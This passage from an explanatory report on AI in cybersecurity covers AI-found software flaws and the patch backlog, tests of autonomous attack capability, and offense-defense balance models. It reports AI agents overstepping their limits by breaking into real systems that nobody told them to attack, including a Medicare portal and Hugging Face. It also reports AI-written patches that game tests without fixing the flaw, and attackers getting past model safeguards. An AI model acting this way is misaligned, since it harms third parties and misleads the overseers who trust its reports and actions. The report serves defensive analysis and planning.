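Permissions should also be easy to withdraw. For the server that the agent wrongly isolated during a migration, *SecODD* recommends giving the agent less autonomy when it lacks information about planned changes, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. If the agent keeps making mistakes on the same kind of critical system, it loses the authority to act on those systems.

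For sign-ins like those from Toronto and Singapore, a SOC could let software suspend an ordinary account if the device is new and there is no record of a trip or a VPN. Suspending a payroll or administrator account would require a call to the manager on duty first. The alert fired at 9:50, so an immediate suspension would have come three minutes before the intruder created the forwarding rule. The suspension would also need a time limit, but an hour would have been too short because the intruder could have returned at 10:50, 15 minutes before the analyst confirmed the attack.

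## Does finding software flaws with AI get them fixed sooner?

Finding flaws with AI often gets them fixed sooner, at least at companies with the staff to fix them. AI has made flaws much quicker to find and somewhat quicker to confirm, and large vendors such as Microsoft are releasing many more fixes than they did a year ago. Open-source projects, many of which rely on a few volunteers, have so far fixed only a small share of those in the largest public record of AI-found flaws. Organizations can then take months to install a fix. Until it is installed, attackers can still use the flaw, and the SOC has to catch them after they get in.

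### A flaw in PHP, from audit to installation

PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites (Whittaker, *PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026). In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. One of them occurs when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). PHP can then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupts the server's memory.

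An outside audit found this flaw in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes why nobody fixed it then. Developers feared that a repair would break other people's software, and nobody knew a way to use the flaw to run code. The few people who understood that part of PHP were also busy, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

In 2026 the security startup Calif used AI to help build working attacks. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a key role in identifying the flaw. An outside review by AI companies alarmed the maintainers in August, and they released the fixes on October 21.

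*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on October 17 and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Whittaker judges that the internet largely escaped a wave of mass hacks.

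| Step | What happened with PHP | Has AI sped it up? | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An audit raised one of the flaws in 2024 | Yes, greatly | Very little |
| Confirmation | Calif built working attacks in 2026 | Yes | Experts checking what the model claims |
| Report | The maintainers became alarmed in August | Partly | Maintainers reading and ranking reports |
| Repair | Work stalled for months, then finished by October | Partly | Agreeing on a design and reviewing the code |
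| Release | Four updated versions came out on October 21 | Little sign of it | Testing and coordination |
| Installation | Many servers were running outdated versions | Little sign of it | Finding affected machines, testing, and waiting for a maintenance window |

PHP's maintainers had known about the memory flaw for up to two years, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped them. AI helped by showing that the flaw was dangerous. The maintainers then took seven to twelve weeks to release a fix.

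### Twice as many flaws, and more that attackers use

Most publicly known flaws get an entry in a catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI.

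Many of these entries come with a fix. Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October, after nearly 1,000 in September, the journalist Brian Krebs reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The October total exceeded the 1,261 flaws Microsoft fixed in all of 2020, the previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A company that owns its code and pays engineers to maintain it can evidently turn many AI discoveries into fixes.

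Attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed steady. If that share holds while the total roughly doubles from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited flaws defenders face also doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that Cisco's threat researchers found 105% more published flaws than a year earlier, but only 37% more additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. On those figures, the share of flaws that were exploited fell by about a third. Greig reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be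 about two-thirds higher than in 2025. The three organizations use different lists, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but all three found an increase.

The share for 2026 could also change, because attackers have had a year or more to use flaws published in 2025 but only days to use those published this November. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). AI may be finding many flaws that are of little use to attackers, or attackers may not have got to them yet.

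### What the Glasswing ledger counts

The AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organizations use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. It has since merged the project into a system of three access tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds.

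VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) harshly criticizes the results. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 1,654 were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger listed 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers and had yet to report 193.

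Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixed flaws on its dashboard for the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two figures and finds both correct. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck has found 442 CVE entries it can attribute to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

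| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck, from the November 2 ledger | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The May figures come from a post on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a fix rate of less than 0.6%. That comparison is unfair because the findings include every crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked them, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

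Even 12% understates the share of these flaws that maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports are new. In the Glasswing ledger, 4,613 of the 7,349 entries appeared after September 8. If a project reported 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fixed each one exactly six months later, they would have fixed only 1,000 of 7,000 flaws, or 14%, after seven months, even though they would eventually fix them all.

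But the age of the reports doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some of the fixes must be for later reports. It could be higher if many of the 1,596 were duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting. Publishing how many of the flaws reported each month were fixed within three, six and twelve months would settle the question.

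Some of the delay occurs before maintainers learn of a flaw. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic lists only 1,862 as reported to maintainers after outside review. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says it holds many confirmed flaws it has not had the capacity to report. Anthropic calls human validation its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

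It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that independent check, leaving maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity. Curl is one well-tested project and may not be typical, but some reports counted as unfixed clearly need no fix.

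KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. It reported about as many flaws per project as Anthropic did (8 compared with an average of 7.5), so the difference in fix rates may come from the checking. The choice of projects or the age of the reports may also explain it. KIberblick is describing its own work, and VulnCheck and Anthropic have commercial interests too, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

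The ledger also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's corporate partners fix in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. The ledger therefore shows the results of AI discovery for open-source projects, which often have the fewest people to fix flaws.

### Why a better finder can lengthen the queue

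Suppose a team receives 100 confirmed flaws a week and repairs 60. The backlog changes each week by

flaws confirmed − flaws repaired = 100 − 60 = 40

If a team repairs 60 flaws a week and its finder brings in 100, 1,040 flaws are waiting after half a year. If the team works in order of arrival, a new flaw then waits about 17 weeks. With a finder that brings in 200 a week, the backlog after half a year is 3,640 and the wait is about 61 weeks. The team still repairs 60 a week, so the better finder does not increase the number of repairs.

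Finding flaws with AI can still improve security if the team repairs the worst ones first. If only ten of each week's 100 flaws are serious, the team can fix all ten and leave only less important flaws in the backlog. But this works only if the severity ratings are reliable. According to figures that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. At those rates, a team with time for 60 repairs a week could fix all of the roughly 51 flaws that maintainers would rate serious, but not all of the roughly 91 that Claude would.

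Since October 26, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. They made the change in response to what they called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

### Can AI write the repairs?

The backlog would shrink if AI could also repair more of the flaws. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws with no human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11.

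The contest showed that automatic repair was possible, but it relied largely on automated tests to judge the results, and a repair can pass its tests without removing the flaw. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, examines this problem. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six real flaws that were serious and complicated. In some runs the model had one attempt, while in others it could respond to a checking tool or explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and how much correct information the model received.

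Mierczuk and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and introduced no errors in the software's behavior. Both models they tested had a low success rate. The models often blocked some ways to exploit the flaw but not others, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Some repairs subtly changed what the software did. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix the original flaw.

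That conclusion is probably too broad. Results on six unusually difficult flaws can't show how models do on ordinary ones, and newer models have overtaken the two tested. But a busy maintainer could easily miss failures like these, because the code looks reasonable and the tests pass. If checking an AI-written repair takes an expert as long as writing one, the team in the queue example still repairs 60 flaws a week. AI would help most where the maintainers already have thorough tests.

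### Three months to install, or one hurried night

A fix protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's count of fixed flaws does not show how many have done so. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that flaws attackers are known to use typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. That delay would remain even if AI could repair flaws instantly. For PHP, a three-month delay would run from October 21 to late January, although mass activity began shortly after the release.

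Larger updates may not delay fixes much. One Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes, so 1,400 fixes don't require 1,400 installations. But a larger update changes more code at once, so there is more to test, and if something breaks, the cause is harder to find.

In November 2026 a run of outages drew attention to that danger. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

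The NSA's outage is the only one that officials linked to the rush to fix flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said the network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements could be true, since scheduled maintenance can include installing a fix, but in that case the work may not have been rushed.

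Microsoft's outage is poor evidence against fixing flaws quickly. The company said that AI was not the cause and traced the outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer. Months of gradual deployment had not exposed the defect. Even so, former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*.

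An organization can fix some flaws on a slower schedule than others. If attackers use only about 1.4% of flaws, spending a week testing a typical fix is usually reasonable. Attacks on the PHP flaws began before the fix came out, so for most servers, waiting a week was much riskier than a failed update. An operator who could not test in time could update a few servers first, or take the website offline for the night. The SOC could meanwhile watch the remaining servers for signs of an attack, provided someone knew which servers ran PHP.

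## How capable are AI systems at attacking on their own, and how much are attackers using them?

The best AI models can now take over a well-secured test network without human help, though no security team was trying to stop them in the hardest such test. Criminals and governments are using AI in real attacks. British officials have seen a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026, mostly against familiar weaknesses. Surveys suggest that there are many more AI-enabled attacks than have been documented, but respondents often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

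### Tests without a security team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated network called Zero Energy for a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a way in. The models started with a network connection but no login, and AISI gave them only the objective.

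*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would do that about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail occasionally. Its runs also typically took longer than the five hours in the headline. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

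Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to alerts. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. The SOC in the Toronto and Singapore example needed 88 minutes, although it got an alert almost immediately and someone read it. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and a setup mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the network was small and had none of the old, forgotten systems that make real companies easier to attack. Zorz adds that AISI expects better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance to improve the results.

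| Test | Task | Result | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small company network, starting from inside | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on another small network, starting from inside | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Zero Energy | Control of the research systems in a hardened network, starting without a login | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol finished none | Automated protection only |

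AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports the results for the two easier networks. Each model made ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between them could be luck. But small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model finishes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 in 10.

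A failed step has few consequences in these tests. AISI explains that it did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would trigger alerts, so the results can't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A real intruder whose failed attempt triggers an alert may not get to try again.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

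The test is now too easy to measure the best models precisely. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts at least eight hours, and did so on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Six tasks are too few to support an exact doubling time, and AISI had few human timings for them. The upward trend is much more certain, partly because software engineering tasks show a similar one, with a doubling time of 4.2 months.

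Finding unknown flaws in real products is still harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an outside lab, reports that the model had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates were between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra's better score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human ratings of difficulty don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety tests also caused concern, and that the company delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities.

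### Attacks that people launched

The first well-documented case of AI doing most of an attack predates these models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Anthropic's model Claude for spying. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work independently.

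People still ran the campaign, choosing the targets and approving the most important steps, so the 10% to 20% of the work left to them was significant. The percentage is more useful for estimating how many more operations attackers could run. If human working time is the only limit and AI takes over 80% of it, the same staff can run five times as many operations. At 90%, they can run ten times as many.

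In October 2026 an attack disrupted the European Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Politico reported that the EU's computer security team had identified the tool used as ARTEX, a free program that uses commercial AI models to automate attacks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first attack involving an AI tool that the EU had reported.

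The Commission has not identified the attackers or explained how much they directed the AI. It found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. It took several services offline as a precaution, so the ten days of disruption don't measure how much damage the AI did.

Another case is less certain. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese government hackers used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen is a defense contractor that wants the United States to invest faster in AI for attack and defense.

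The clearest evidence of wider use comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In late November, it said that organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving AI attack tools, and that it had seen a marked rise since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The article gives no count from the agency, so the rise could be from a very low level.

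Only three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both observations can be right. Attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, the evidence may have reached the NCSC late, or its staff may have learned to recognize the AI tools.

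### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI agents have also broken into real systems when their operators did not intend it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare system. OpenAI told the government only in September, according to The News International's *Australia says OpenAI AI agent hacked government system, but informed months later* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent is not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). An organization that misses such an intrusion depends on the agent's operator to notice and report it promptly.

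Operators don't always notice when their AI systems attack someone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, during a July test of their maximum hacking ability. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the intrusion lasted days and that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

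AISI, which tests AI models for the UK government, had a similar accident. It ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs (8%) an agent acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

These cases show that AI agents can reach real systems without a person directing each step, but not that criminals are adopting AI. They are also weak evidence of sophistication. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means.

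### Under three hours to privileged access

According to Martin, the FBI warned in November that some intrusions using ARTEX had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access gives an intruder administrator-level control over at least part of a network. The three hours include the time spent getting in, so going from entry to privileged access took even less time.

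The FBI's figure describes only some intrusions, so it can't show how fast intruders usually move or whether AI has made them faster overall. A SOC can still use it for planning. If an attack of this kind starts at 1 a.m. and raises an alert at 2 a.m., the intruder may have administrator-level control by 4 a.m. A team that reads the alert at 9 a.m. would be five hours behind that point, even if its AI assistant then finishes the investigation in two minutes.

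Some real intrusions were much faster than GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours in Zero Energy, but this doesn't mean ARTEX is more capable. ARTEX's users can choose poorly protected targets, while AISI gave its models one hardened network and a specific goal.

### How much time do access controls buy?

AI companies can restrict their strongest models to approved users, as OpenAI did when it gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August. They can't do this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

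OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the same gap applies, attackers will be able to download a model of similar ability in May or June 2027. A company that starts an eight-month pilot when defenders first get access to a restricted model would therefore still be piloting it when attackers have an equivalent that nobody can withdraw.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch's later estimate is within that range, so it doesn't show that the gap is growing again. The Decoder notes that open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks in an outside evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier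 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some attackers don't have to wait for open models. The spies in Anthropic's case got past Claude's safeguards, ARTEX works with commercial models, and the NCSC says illegal resellers offer access to such models. Access controls may delay these attackers by much less than six months.

Restricting Anthropic's Mythos still has some value, though Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate moot. A six-month delay is long enough to fix many flaws, at least for companies with Microsoft's resources. Controls also let a company see what its users are doing, which is how Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign and shut it down. If the spies had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have done either.

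The delay helps less where users are slow to receive fixes. Epoch reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### Did 78% of organizations really see AI-enabled attacks?

In mid-2026, SANS reported that 78% of organizations had seen AI-enabled attacks. Only 45% said they had confirmed one, while the other 33% merely suspected it. (The 78% of SANS respondents whose organizations use AI in their own security is a separate figure.)

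Even "confirmed" is hard to interpret, because victims usually see what an attacker did but not how the attacker decided to do it. A fluent phishing email could come from a language model or a careful criminal. Few companies have evidence as good as Anthropic's or the EU team's. Anthropic knew that AI was doing most of the spying because the attackers were using its own model, Claude, and the EU's team reportedly recognized a known tool.

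The respondents and the NCSC are probably counting different things. The 45% figure is believable if a single AI-written email or cloned voice counts as an AI-enabled attack, but if the attack has to involve an agent breaking into a network largely on its own, the figure is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's marked rise, which began only after SANS published its figure. The 78% is therefore best understood as the share of respondents who believe they have met some form of AI in an attack. The true share could be higher, since victims can also fail to notice AI. SANS could make its next survey much more informative by asking what the AI did and how the respondent knew.

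### Do attackers have an adoption lag too?

Attackers also take time to adopt AI, but apparently not long once someone packages it into a tool for them. ARTEX came out in July 2026, the marked rise that the NCSC reported began in September, and by November the FBI said criminals and governments were using ARTEX prolifically. That suggests a lag of two to four months, though the lag was about ten months if measured from Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025.

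The difference suggests that a lack of skill was holding many attackers back. A state-backed group could build its own system in 2025, while less skilled attackers may have needed a ready-made one. Cheap open models also improved over those months, so the packaging may not fully explain the difference. The NCSC attributes the lower costs to available tools combined with cheap models.

Unreliable AI is less of a problem for attackers than for a SOC. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A criminal who tries a useless password loses a few minutes and can move on to another company. But the NCSC says the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, which is a serious drawback for a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year. It also means investigators may be seeing mostly the careless users of AI.

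Criminals who want money have another limit, because they still have to collect and launder it. Suppose a ransomware gang breaks into 10 companies a month and has enough negotiators and launderers to handle 12. If AI lets it break into 40, it can still collect from only 12, which is 20% more than before. The gang could choose the 12 richest victims, so its income might rise by more. Spies and attackers who only want to cause disruption don't have this limit.

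Attackers also have less need for AI that can discover new methods because old ones still work. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses it has seen attackers exploit with these tools are new, and that basic security practices would prevent nearly all of the attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than change their goals. An attacker who can already get in with an exposed password gains little from a cleverer model but a lot from one that can search thousands of organizations for such passwords overnight. Small organizations that were never worth a skilled attacker's time may therefore notice the change first.

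## What does slow adoption by defenders do to the balance between attack and defense?

Slow adoption probably shifts the balance toward attackers, but unevenly. Organizations that were already slow to patch and respond lose the most, and their customers suffer much of the damage. A few large providers can protect many of these organizations without waiting for each one to integrate AI, so the lag may do less harm than one would expect from the adoption figures. Nobody has measured the shift directly, so the evidence is theory, simple models and a few past attacks.

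### Skill, investment and the number of flaws

People often assume that attackers have the advantage because a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. Scholars also lean toward this view but have reached no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance between attack and defense exists only for a particular operation between particular opponents, not for cyberspace as a whole. It depends on each side's benefits minus its costs. A side's costs rise with the complexity of its goal and fall with its skill at managing complicated technology. Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defense to poor management. Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges, shows that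 attacks are not always easy. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The attackers needed to know how the centrifuges worked, and such knowledge is rarely stored on a computer.

On this account, an AI tool does little to shift the balance toward defenders until their organization can manage it. A company that connects an agent to its logs and puts someone in charge of it makes its defense cheaper. A company that buys the same agent without taking these steps only has another complicated system to maintain.

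Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examine what happens when both sides invest more. In their model, a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, and their expected number is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 flaws that the defender hasn't found. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to zero when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so extra effort leaves the attacker with fewer to use. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws would have the same effect as more investment.

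The model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but the backlog of AI-found flaws shows that fixing can lag far behind finding. The right-hand column below shows the model's results when an organization installs only half of the fixes.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws if the organization installs every fix | Usable flaws if it installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
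| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

An organization that installs only half of the available patches never reaches the point where better tools on both sides make it safer. The same progress in AI can therefore help a company that patches quickly and harm one that patches slowly. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that developers add no new flaws in the meantime, but in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them.

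### How AI could tip the balance

*Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a brief from a research center at Georgetown University, collects arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and examines how AI would change each one. Lohn finds no single answer. AI could take on tedious work that overwhelms defenders, such as cleaning up old code and installing updates. But this work has to be reliable, because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. Attackers care less about errors and more about novelty, and AI developers also get the most credit for novelty.

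Even without better AI, defenders have the advantage of being able to build delays into their systems. For example, they can slow suspicious connections or require a person to confirm before anyone encrypts critical files. Confirming takes an honest administrator a few seconds but can remove most of an AI attacker's speed. Lohn is more worried about an adoption lag, in which both sides get the same capability but defenders struggle to put it into use for practical or organizational reasons.

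In May 2025, Lohn considered layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that used Claude, Lohn was warning that AI-assisted hacking threatened such defenses, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the US think tank CNAS, concludes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them watch large networks and respond quickly. It names three developments that could reverse this: the rising cost of running the best models, attacks that AI carries out from start to finish, and unreliable AI, which hurts careful defenders more than reckless attackers.

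Defenders have to test many systems, while attackers can choose a few, so defenders face a larger bill. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy test network cost a median of $168 each. At that price, a defender would pay $168,000 to test 1,000 systems, while an attacker would pay $1,680 to attack ten of them. Cheaper models don't change this ratio, but they can make the defender's bill affordable. *Tipping the Scales* reports that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the defender's bill would fall to $16,800 or less after a year, but by then the attacker may be using a newer, more expensive model on the same ten systems.

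In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC sees only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for defense by 2027. It therefore expects that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It also considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. The Zero Energy results make that forecast look too cautious, although nobody was defending the network. If attackers have automated sooner than the NCSC expected, the more vulnerable organizations have had less time to catch up.

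An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a similar divide but gives a less alarming picture of the strongest organizations. Their large networks give defensive AI more data to learn from, so the article predicts that automation will make the least difference where government hackers attack well-funded targets. Its evidence runs only to early 2025, before the best models could take over test networks.

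### An illustrative race

Slow adoption could cause defenders to start losing to attackers even if their own performance stays the same. In an example with invented times, an attacker needs 48 hours to get from first entry to serious damage. Ordinary defenders find and contain the attack in 24 hours, and defenders that have integrated AI do it in 6, so both prevent the damage. If AI then cuts the attack to 12 hours, defenders with integrated AI still contain it in time, but ordinary defenders don't. If 36% of defenders have integrated AI, as in Crowley's survey, the other 64% can no longer prevent the damage.

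| Assumption changed | Ordinary defenders | AI-integrated defenders | Share of defenders that lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (12-hour attack, 36% integrated) | Lose | Win | 64% |
| 50% have integrated AI | Lose | Win | 50% |
| AI cuts the attack only to 25 hours | Win | Win | 0% |
| AI cuts the attack to 5 hours | Lose | Lose | 100% |
| Ordinary defenders respond in 11 hours | Win | Win | 0% |
| AI-integrated defenders need 13 hours | Lose | Lose | 100% |

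The times matter more than the share integrated, but only when one crosses another. Ordinary defenders who improve from 24 hours to 13 gain nothing, while those who reach 11 win every time. Real attacks vary too much for such sharp limits. In a smoother version, an attack takes T hours on average, and an attacker who is still working has the same chance of finishing in any given hour. If the defender responds after R hours, the chance that the attacker finishes first is

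1 − e^(−R/T)

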